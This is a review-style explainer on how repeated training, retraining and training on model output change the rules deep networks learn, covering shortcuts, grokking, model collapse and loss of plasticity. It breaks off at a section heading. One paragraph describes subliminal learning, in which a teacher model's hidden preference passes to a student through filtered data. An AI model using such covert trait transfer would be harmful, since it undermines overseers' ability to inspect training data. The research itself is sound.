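# How repeated training and training on model output change what deep networks learn

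## Learned rules and three kinds of repeated training

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and only slightly on instructions written by a programmer. It consists of many simple units in successive layers. Each unit adds up signals from the previous layer, and a number called a weight determines how much each signal counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry compares the units to neurons and the weights to the synapses that link them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

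After first training a network, developers usually train it for longer, retrain it on new data, or, increasingly, train it on text or images that other networks produced. Each practice can change how the network arrives at its answers.

Training uses a loss, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the wanted output. For a language model, the wanted output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text. If the network gave that token probability p, the loss is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. To lower the loss L, gradient descent calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. It repeats this over many batches of data, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. The procedure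 doesn't specify how the network should reach its answers, so the network can learn any weights that lower the loss, including ones that exploit a coincidence in the data.

During training, developers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run the same test on the network at many stages of training. The developers of the open language model Olmo 3 released all of their checkpoints (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying such a series to embryology because it traces how a mechanism formed and which others it replaced, whereas most earlier work analyzed only the finished network.

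### What it means for a network to follow a rule

A learned rule is a regularity that describes how a trained network turns inputs into outputs, whether or not anything in the network states it explicitly. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, draws on the philosopher Martin Davies to distinguish three meanings of "following a rule". An expert system follows explicit rules by storing a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looking it up. A neural network stores no such statements, since its weights do not correspond one by one to rules.

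The other extreme is mere conformity, where the behaviour matches the rule and we can infer nothing more. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs without error. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but it wouldn't show what inside the network produces the answer.

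Tacit knowledge, as Davies called it, lies between these. Here the rule describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour, so changing the structure changes the behaviour predictably. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding argues that language models can, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited an association inside a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding calls such evidence preliminary.

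*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes a general form of the cat-and-dog problem from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers, including a benchmark, rules out every such alternative. When Barman and colleagues gave language models sums with more digits than those in their training, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to very poor just past the familiar length.

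The sceptical argument applies to people as much as to networks, and Kripke's answer was that a community keeps correcting its members. The narrower, practical lesson for networks is that a test can distinguish two rules only on cases where they disagree. When several rules fit the data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

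### Heuristics, algorithms and circuits

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiments with the question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The correct algorithm retrieves both areas, about 552,000 and 8.5 million square kilometres, and returns the country with the larger one. A heuristic is a learned rule that takes little computation and often gives the right answer without using the correct algorithm. One heuristic picks the more familiar name, which is France, with 211.5 million mentions in the training text against Brazil's 67.3 million. Another picks whichever country comes first in the question. Countries mentioned more often also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a network that relies on familiarity lowers its loss without having learned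 any country's area.

To find out which rule a network follows, Chan and colleagues asked it about many pairs of names at each checkpoint, always in both orders. They then fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the network's choices from how often each name had appeared so far, its position in the question, and the true values. If the predictions get much worse without one of these factors, that factor accounts for much of the network's behaviour. The method tracks rules through training very well, but it uses behaviour alone, so in Budding's terms it establishes only conformity.

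In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Budding recounts the well-known case of an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Every horse photograph in both the training and test sets carried the watermark, so relying on it did not lower the classifier's test score.

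Some researchers look inside networks for circuits, the parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located the circuit that the language model Llama3-8B uses for short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity from a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

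Each of these neurons responds to a numerical pattern rather than performing the subtraction itself. One, for example, responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every answer in that range. The model gets the right answer because many neurons raise its probability at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A large enough collection of crude rules can be right most of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from an algorithm except on problems the rules don't cover.

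Single neurons are often a poor unit for this kind of study because, as Kendiukhov explains, one neuron may help represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to a recognisable property of the input. Here, interpreting a network means explaining its behaviour in terms of its features and circuits. A network becomes harder to interpret when these explanations grow longer or cover less of its behaviour.

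### Three kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of repeated training is to train longer on the same data. Gradient descent continues from the current weights, using examples from the same source.

Developers also train in successive rounds on new data. Olmo 3's first stage drew on a pool of 9 trillion tokens, followed by a stage of more specialised text such as mathematics and code, one for long documents, and further stages after that. Training on a stream of new tasks with no planned end is called continual learning. Its two characteristic hazards are catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill when it trains on something new, and loss of plasticity, in which it becomes less able to keep learning new things. The term plasticity comes from brain science, where researchers also study representational drift, in which the set of neurons that encode something gradually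 changes while behaviour stays the same.

The remaining kind is training on model output. Data that a model produced are synthetic data, and data from the original source, such as human writing or photographs, are real data. One cycle in which a model is trained and then produces data for the next model is a generation, and several generations in a row make up recursive training. The schemes differ in what each generation trains on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the general case as a mixture:

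pᵢ₊₁ = α·q + β·pᵢ + γ·p₀

Here p₀ is the distribution of the original data, pᵢ is the distribution that supplied the previous training set, and q is the distribution of the newest model's output. The shares α, β and γ add up to 1.

Under replacement, α is 1: each generation discards all earlier data and trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, each generation keeps everything and adds to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two by training small language models on children's stories and adding an equally large synthetic set each time. By the tenth generation under such a scheme, only a tenth of the training data is original, although none of it has gone. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. What counts as real depends on where the chain begins.)

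Mixing sets the proportion of real data directly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) distinguishes accumulation from a scheme that adds only the latest model's output to the original data and discards older synthetic data. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), synthetic data ranged from none to half of the training mixture over one to three rounds, which is very different from endless replacement.

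Selection is the choice of which model outputs to train on. A developer may keep only solutions that pass a strict check, apply a light filter, or keep everything. Two experiments with the same proportion of synthetic data can differ completely in how they select it. A check also adds information from outside the model, such as whether an answer is correct.

### What carries over: weights or data

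In recursive training, the new generation can either continue from its predecessor's weights or start afresh with only the data. Summaries of the research often skip this choice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave every generation new random weights, so anything a model shared with its predecessor, apart from its design, had to come through text. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) instead trained image generators by resuming each round from the previous weights, on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The language-model experiments of Shumailov and colleagues fall in between. Each generation started from a pretrained model and then trained on its predecessor's output, so knowledge from pretraining did not have to be passed on through the synthetic text.

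A model can pass on different things through its weights than through its output. If the model never produces some rare fact, a successor that starts from random weights cannot learn that fact from the model's output, but one that inherits the model's weights may still hold it. The successor that inherits weights also inherits any problems with them. For example, if the model has become slow to learn, that successor will be too, while starting from random weights removes the problem.

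Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared the routes directly. They took OPT-125M, a small language model, and about 1,000 passages of technical documentation. In every generation the current model wrote a continuation of each passage, and the next model trained for five epochs on the continuations alone. In one series each new model restarted from the original weights, and in the other it kept its predecessor's. To measure variety, Gu and colleagues turned the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into points in a space of 384 dimensions and calculated

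log det G = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₃₈₄

where each λ measures how widely the answers spread along one independent direction. The sum falls when answers crowd together. After 50 generations it had fallen by about 151 in the series that restarted and by about 1,537 in the series that carried its weights over. Averaged over the 384 directions, each λ shrank to roughly two thirds of its starting value in the first case and to less than a fiftieth in the second.

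That is a very large gap, but two things weaken it as evidence about inherited weights. First, Gu and colleagues also calculated a more conservative measure, which makes a worst-case allowance for answers outside the sample. It fell by about 142 in the series that restarted and by only 2 in the series that carried weights over. They interpret the disagreement between the two measures as an early warning of collapse, and their counts of repeated phrases, which rose more with inherited weights, support this interpretation. Second, the fiftieth model in the series that carried weights over had been through 250 epochs of fine-tuning, against five for its counterpart, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of inheriting weights from the effect of training fifty times as long.

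Data alone can carry traits that nobody would notice by reading it. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a preference for some animal produces data, a filter removes every explicit reference to the animal, and a "student" trained on the rest still acquires the preference. Earlier results suggested that this worked only if teacher and student had started from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models need not share starting weights, training corpus, size or architecture.

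### Model collapse and its neighbours

Model collapse is the degradation of models through recursive training. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses the rare cases in the tail of the distribution, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. A claim that collapse did or did not happen therefore means little unless its author says which definition applies.

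Three similar terms need keeping apart from it, and Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, discuss two of them:

- Catastrophic forgetting comes from interference between old and new tasks, and needs no synthetic data.
- Mode collapse is the failure of an image generator to produce whole categories of its training images, and can happen in a single training run on real photographs, although one of the eight definitions of model collapse overlaps with it.
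- Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers, when the internal representations of all examples of a class converge on one point, and it is often beneficial.

### The claim and five views of repetition

The claim at issue is that repetition moves networks away from their first heuristics and makes them harder to interpret. Its two halves can come apart. A network that gave up a bag of heuristics for one exact algorithm would have changed its rules and might well be easier to explain. Five views of what repetition does bear on the claim:

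- Longer training replaces shortcuts with better rules.
- Repeated retraining reduces a network's ability to learn.
- Training on model output degrades each generation.
- Keeping the real data prevents collapse.
- Repeated learning from outputs amplifies the learner's own biases.

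## The view that longer training replaces shortcuts with better rules

On this view, learning consists of moving away from early heuristics. Gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss fastest at that moment, so a crude rule that helps a little on very many examples tends to appear before an exact rule that helps on a few. The crude rule should not last, because examples that the network already predicts well have little effect on further training. With a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, each example pushes on the network's output in proportion to 1 − p. Once the network follows a crude rule, most of the remaining pressure therefore comes from the examples that the rule gets wrong.

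If longer training replaces shortcuts with better rules, a series of checkpoints should show simple rules first and more complex, more accurate ones later, in a predictable order. Several groups have mostly found this pattern in the early part of training. The evidence that the sequence ends in an exact rule is much more mixed.

### From familiar names to actual areas

Chan and colleagues trained small language models, each with 163 million weights, from scratch on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Models of this size did not learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so the researchers added a varying number of artificial sentences stating which of two countries is larger.

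The formula that they fitted to a model's choices at each checkpoint gives the probability that it picks the first-named country, e₁, over the other one, e₂:

P(e₁) = σ( b + u · log[count(e₁)/count(e₂)] + v · log[area(e₁)/area(e₂)] )

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, "count" is how many times a country has been mentioned so far, and the fit determines b, u and v. The count term favours France over Brazil, and the area term does the opposite. The constant b measures any preference for one position in the question, and asking about each pair in both orders keeps count and area from affecting it. A term's importance is how many percentage points of accuracy the formula loses without it.

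When 0.1% of the training tokens came from the artificial sentences, the models went through three phases. Familiarity mattered most at first, with a peak at step 200 of about 7,500, and faded by step 1,000. The models then chose mostly by position, whichever countries the question named. From about step 2,500 the true areas began to predict the choices, and their importance rose steadily from there. The familiarity phase was almost identical whatever the share of artificial sentences, but the later phases depended on it heavily:

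| Share of artificial sentences | Choosing by position | Choosing by true area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lasts until training ends | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Lasts until training ends | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The models trained on the largest number of artificial sentences could have memorised the answers, since training and test covered the same countries. To check this, Chan and colleagues trained another model on the 1% mixture but withheld 4,644 of the 23,220 possible country pairs. Late in training, the true areas predicted the model's choices on the withheld pairs about as well as on the others, which is good evidence that it had learned a general rule.

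Chan and colleagues also found a cause for the familiarity phase. In ordinary text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. When they selected text in which every country appeared about equally often, the familiarity phase became much weaker. When they also evened out the artificial sentences, it nearly vanished, and the correct comparison emerged earliest. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, which they could not correct for. Still, the result fits the view's prediction that training reaches the better rule sooner when the pattern a shortcut depends on is absent.

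They repeated the analysis on OLMo-2, a family of open language models in four sizes, to find out whether larger models follow the same course on natural text alone. All four first used familiarity and then position. The model with 13 billion weights began to use the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion after about 400 billion tokens.

Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, including films' release years and universities' endowments. Each had two variants, picking the larger item and picking the smaller one. At the earliest checkpoint, familiarity was the most important factor in the model's answers in 15 of the 18 variants. In eight of those 15, the model had to pick the smaller item, and the more familiar name was usually wrong, so the early rule cannot just be partial knowledge of the answers. The model skipped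 a phase on some tasks, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

### Word statistics before context

Comparing countries is a narrow test. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked more generally how far simple word statistics explain a model's predictions. They mainly used n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A word's unigram probability is how common it is overall, its bigram probability is how often it follows the word before it, and its 5-gram probability takes the previous four words into account.

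Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 snapshots of models with three architectures. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The others were Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. In all of them, predictions first came to resemble unigram probabilities, then bigram, and so on up to 5-grams. As the predictions moved closer to each longer n-gram, they matched the shorter ones less well. The researchers also trained small models of all three architectures on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. This suggests that the sequence results from the task of predicting the next word, whatever the design of the network.

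Michaelov and colleagues report that three heuristics explain "up to 98% of the variance" in the models' behaviour. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability a model gives to a word from the word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in those log-probabilities only in the best-fitting model, at the early point in training when word frequency has its greatest influence. Across models, the figure at that point ranged from 86% to 98%. It then fell sharply, and fell furthest in the largest models, although after the earliest steps it never went below 50%.

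The 98% figure does not mean that heuristics produce that share of a trained model's correct answers. It is also a correlation, so it does not establish that the network computes n-grams internally. The correlation's rise and fall supports the view better than its peak does. Simple statistics account for almost all of the models' behavior early in training and much less of it later, and the larger models start to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the same late period.

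Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a very small transformer, with two layers and about 3 million weights, and looked inside it for comparable stages. To divide its training into stages without deciding beforehand what to look for, they estimated a number λ, the local learning coefficient. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A low λ means there are many ways to change the weights without raising the loss, which is a sign of a simple solution. They set the boundaries between stages at periods when λ briefly stopped changing.

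Most of the resulting stages matched a recognisable change in the network:

- Up to step 900, it learned bigram statistics.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four words.
- Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit. If "the cat" occurred earlier in a text and the text has now reached "the" again, this circuit raises the probability of "cat".

An induction circuit works on pairs of words that never occurred together in training, so it improves on stored statistics. Its parts had begun to connect during the previous stage, before the output measurably changed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) later found much the same overall development in four copies of this network that started from different random weights. They also found a structure for counting spaces that earlier studies of the network had missed, so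 the list of stages is probably incomplete.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, began to distinguish classes of verbs at least as early as it began to distinguish single verbs within a class. They compared its predictions after different verbs at 450 checkpoints during training. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" take a recipient after "to", whereas "go" and "walk" take a place. The model began to separate these two classes about 50 steps before it treated verbs within a class differently. For another pair of classes, the two changes began together. Differences between single verbs kept growing until training ended. The model's early rules about verbs were therefore general but crude, and later training added detail.

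### Grokking: from memorised answers to trigonometry

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote down the complete rule that a small network had learned by the end of training, which nobody can yet do for a language model. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where results wrap round at 113 as hours wrap round at 12, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and they tested it on the rest.

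The network quickly reached perfect accuracy on its training questions but did badly on unseen ones for thousands of epochs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind the correct answers:

1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine.
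2. It combines the angles for a and b using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result represents the angle for a + b, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn ends where it began.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds these scores over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the highest total to the correct answer.

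The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total score falls well below that of the right answer.

Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. This is evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, not only of conformity.

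Knowing the final algorithm also made it possible to look for it earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training questions without them. Their measurements divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** The network learns its training questions by heart. The five frequencies play no part.
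- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Removing the five frequencies does more and more damage, so the network increasingly relies on the algorithm. Its accuracy on unseen questions is still poor, because the memorised answers interfere.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised answers fade, and accuracy on unseen questions jumps.

The visible jump therefore came last. Someone who tested only the network's behaviour would have dated the change thousands of epochs too late and mistaken a gradual process for a sudden one.

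Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, showed that this algorithm is one case of a more general method. The numbers under modular addition form a mathematical group, as do the 120 ways of reordering five objects. For any finite group, a network can represent each element by a matrix, multiply the matrices for a and b, and read off the answer that fits the product. With long training, the small networks in the study consistently learned this method on several groups, but their circuits differed. The matrices they used and the order in which they learned them varied with the random starting weights. In one network, the first set of matrices appeared around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000.

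### Why less data can reverse the change

The memorised answers already gave perfect training accuracy, so it isn't obvious why gradient descent should replace them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the answer to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network answers correctly, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights toward zero. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same confidence with smaller weights. If both circuits give the right training answers, the total loss is lower when the network relies mostly on the more efficient one.

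Memorising becomes less efficient with every additional example, whereas the trigonometric algorithm is equally efficient however many examples there are. The algorithm is therefore more efficient than memorising only above a critical dataset size. Even above that size, the network memorises first because it learns the algorithm more slowly, then gradually shifts to the algorithm.

Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency argument by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the networks using the trigonometric circuit did not.

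The argument also implies that the change can be reversed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had reached 100% accuracy on modular addition and continued to train them on a small part of the same data. Nothing in this data contradicted the algorithm, yet when the remaining set was below the critical size, accuracy on the other questions fell to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking. Memorising a few examples takes smaller weights than running the algorithm, so the same pressure towards small weights that had favoured the algorithm now favoured memorisation. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, because that strength changes how strongly training favours the circuit with smaller weights but not which circuit that is. Other algorithmic tasks gave similar results.

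Near the critical size, networks can also stop improving at partial accuracy on unseen questions. This happened in at least six of 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. One of these networks settled at 83%.

Ungrokking counts against any simple version of the view, since it shows that training can undo a better rule as well as build one. This also makes grokking a useful guide to what retraining does. The outcome depends on the data that the network is training on now. The theory has gaps, however. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it takes longer. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a preference similar to weight decay's, but they do not demonstrate this. Their account of the sudden jump also assumes that there is nothing between pure memorisation and a complete general solution, which is true of few realistic tasks.

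### Where heuristics persist

In the small models that Chan and colleagues trained, the preference for familiar names weakened but never went away. Late in training, the models were still more accurate on pairs whose larger country was also the more familiar one. Similarly, Michaelov and colleagues found that even models whose predictions had moved towards 5-grams gave common words more probability than the 5-grams justified. In both cases, the models came to rely mostly on a new rule, but the old one still had some influence.

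The two smaller OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, never got past choosing by position. Their scores on comparing the areas of countries fit the view poorly. The 1-billion model was right 67% of the time after 5 billion tokens, 44% after about 700 billion and 61% after 4 trillion. The 7-billion model started and ended at about 65%. A model that always chooses by position gets each pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%. Choosing the more familiar country does somewhat better than chance, so for this question the later rule was worse than the earlier one. This can happen because gradient descent lowers the loss over the whole training text, and very little of that text compares the areas of countries.

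A regression model in the study by Hoogland and colleagues got worse in a different way. This network, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a numerical relationship from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Longer training had made its rule more specialised, which helps only if later inputs resemble the training data.

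Arithmetic is the hardest case for the view because a short, exact algorithm exists. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know whether the "bag of heuristics" was only a stage in training, preceded or followed by a different mechanism. They examined the language model Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

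They found no sign of a replacement. The heuristic neurons of the finished model appeared gradually over the whole period. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that survived to the end already accounted for most of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy (79% on average). Switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so a competing mechanism probably contributed little. Training seems to have enlarged and refined one collection of heuristics, though what came before step 23,000 is unknown.

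Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why Llama3-8B gets some problems wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so missing heuristics don't explain the errors. But the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct number. One limitation is that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, while the methods people learn at school work digit by digit. A model that reads separate digits might learn something else.

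Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, dispute the conclusion. They studied Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and the closely related Llama3.1-8B. They found that all three models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, much as the small network of Nanda and colleagues combines angles.

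Their main evidence comes from GPT-J, where, like Nikankin and colleagues, they transplanted activity from one problem into another. Inserting the internal state for a different first number raised the score of the answer that matched the new number by about 8.3. Inserting only the fitted helix, which has nine components, still raised it by about 7.2, so the helix carries most of what the model uses to add. The helix was less successful on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

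The two accounts may be closer than they seem. A circle of period 2 represents whether a number is odd or even, and one of period 10 represents its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds to even numbers as a heuristic, but it could also be a small part of a trigonometric calculation. If so, many crude neurons together would carry out a rough version of the algorithm. An exact version would make no mistakes, but on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B was right 77.2% of the time, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Under either account, Pythia-6.9B finished training without a reliable method for adding two-digit numbers.

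### What separates the two outcomes

One difference is how much of the loss depends on the task. In modular addition, the network had nothing else to learn. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, the correct comparison emerged when the artificial sentences made up 0.1% of the training tokens, but not when they made up 0.01%. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the smaller share is about 5,000 sentences, far fewer than the 23,220 pairs of countries. For language models in general, any one skill accounts for a tiny part of the loss, so a heuristic can survive for a long time because correcting it would reduce the loss so little.

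What the algorithm has to replace also matters. Memorised sums fit the training data perfectly, so only a secondary pressure such as weight decay can favour the algorithm over them, and the number of different examples determines which of the two it favours. In contrast, a preference for the first-named country gets many training sentences wrong, so the loss itself favours the correct comparison, in proportion to how often such sentences occur. Both studies found a threshold in the amount of data, but the thresholds have different causes, and neither can be used to predict the other.

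Ordinary arithmetic probably looks so unlike grokking because it has a range of partial solutions. Varma and colleagues expect a sudden change only when there are no circuits of intermediate quality between memorising and the full algorithm. Ordinary arithmetic has many such circuits, since a neuron that recognises the approximate size of the answer, or its last digit, already lowers the loss. A network can improve by adding more of these neurons and never has to switch to a different method. As its answers get better, training changes it less, because examples that it predicts well have little effect on the weights. Nikankin and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that models learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them.

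Longer training does not always make up for a model's smaller size. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was still choosing by position after about 3.9 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as the 32-billion-parameter model had seen when it began to compare true areas.

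## The view that repeated retraining reduces a network's ability to learn

A network can replace a poor rule with a better one only if further training still changes it in useful ways. The experiments on longer training used data from the same source throughout, but many researchers have found a loss of plasticity, or ability to learn, in networks that train on new data in successive rounds. If the effect is general, repeated training eventually stops replacing a network's early rules and makes them harder to overwrite.

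Loss of plasticity covers two failures. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) calls them loss of trainability and loss of generalisability. A network that has lost trainability can no longer reduce its loss on new training data, or does so only slowly. A network that has lost generalisability fits the new training data well but does worse on unseen examples than a fresh network would. Both differ from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but may still learn new ones quickly.

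### Resuming from old weights

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, documented a clear loss of generalisability. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network trained on a random half of the images until it stopped improving, then continued from those weights on the whole set (a "warm start"). Another trained on the whole set from random weights. The two fitted the training images equally well, but their accuracy on held-out images differed:

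| Model and training method | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each step. Logistic regression has no hidden layers and its loss has a single minimum, so the starting point should matter little, and the results showed that it had little effect.

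Even a few epochs on the first half of the data reduced the network's final accuracy, although that data wasn't misleading. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the dataset grew. Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took as long as it did from random weights, and the final weights bore little relation to the starting ones, so the network had apparently lost what it learned in the first round. The size of the effect depends on the task. On SVHN, an easier image dataset, the 18-layer network trained with Adam lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

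Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called "shrink and perturb", which multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which answer it ranks first. The method closed the gap in several settings, and the networks still fitted the training data faster than fresh ones.

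### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested what happens after many more rounds of training. They paired the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make simple tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained for 250 epochs on 1,200 images, then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next task, except those leading into the two output units, which the researchers reset. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

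The networks got up to 88% of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy at every step size in the comparison had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

Accuracy on new images cannot separate the two failures, but another of their experiments comes closer to measuring trainability. The network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. In each task, it saw each of the 60,000 images once and was scored as it went, so it could not do well by memorising repeated examples. Performance improved over the first few tasks and then fell steadily, up to the 800th. Small networks lost the most ability to learn, but networks with 10,000 units per layer also lost some.

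A few rounds of retraining can still help. In a third experiment, Dohare and colleagues began with five categories of images and added five more at a time, keeping the old images in the training set. The network that carried its weights over did better than one retrained from scratch until there were about 40 categories. With all 100, it was 5% less accurate than the one retrained from scratch.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units while training continues:

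1. It keeps a running score u for every hidden unit, u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| adds up the sizes of its outgoing weights, so a low score means that the unit contributes little to the next layer.
2. At long intervals, it selects the unit with the lowest score in a layer. In the experiment with 100 categories, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates.
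3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset itself doesn't disturb what later layers receive.
4. It protects the new unit from another reset for a fixed number of updates, because its score also starts at zero.

With this change, the network kept its ability to learn throughout and reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 categories. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continuing source of randomness. But in their own experiments, a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds no randomness, kept improving over at least 5,000 of the paired ImageNet tasks. On the scrambled digits, weight decay only reduced the loss of plasticity.

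### What changes inside the network

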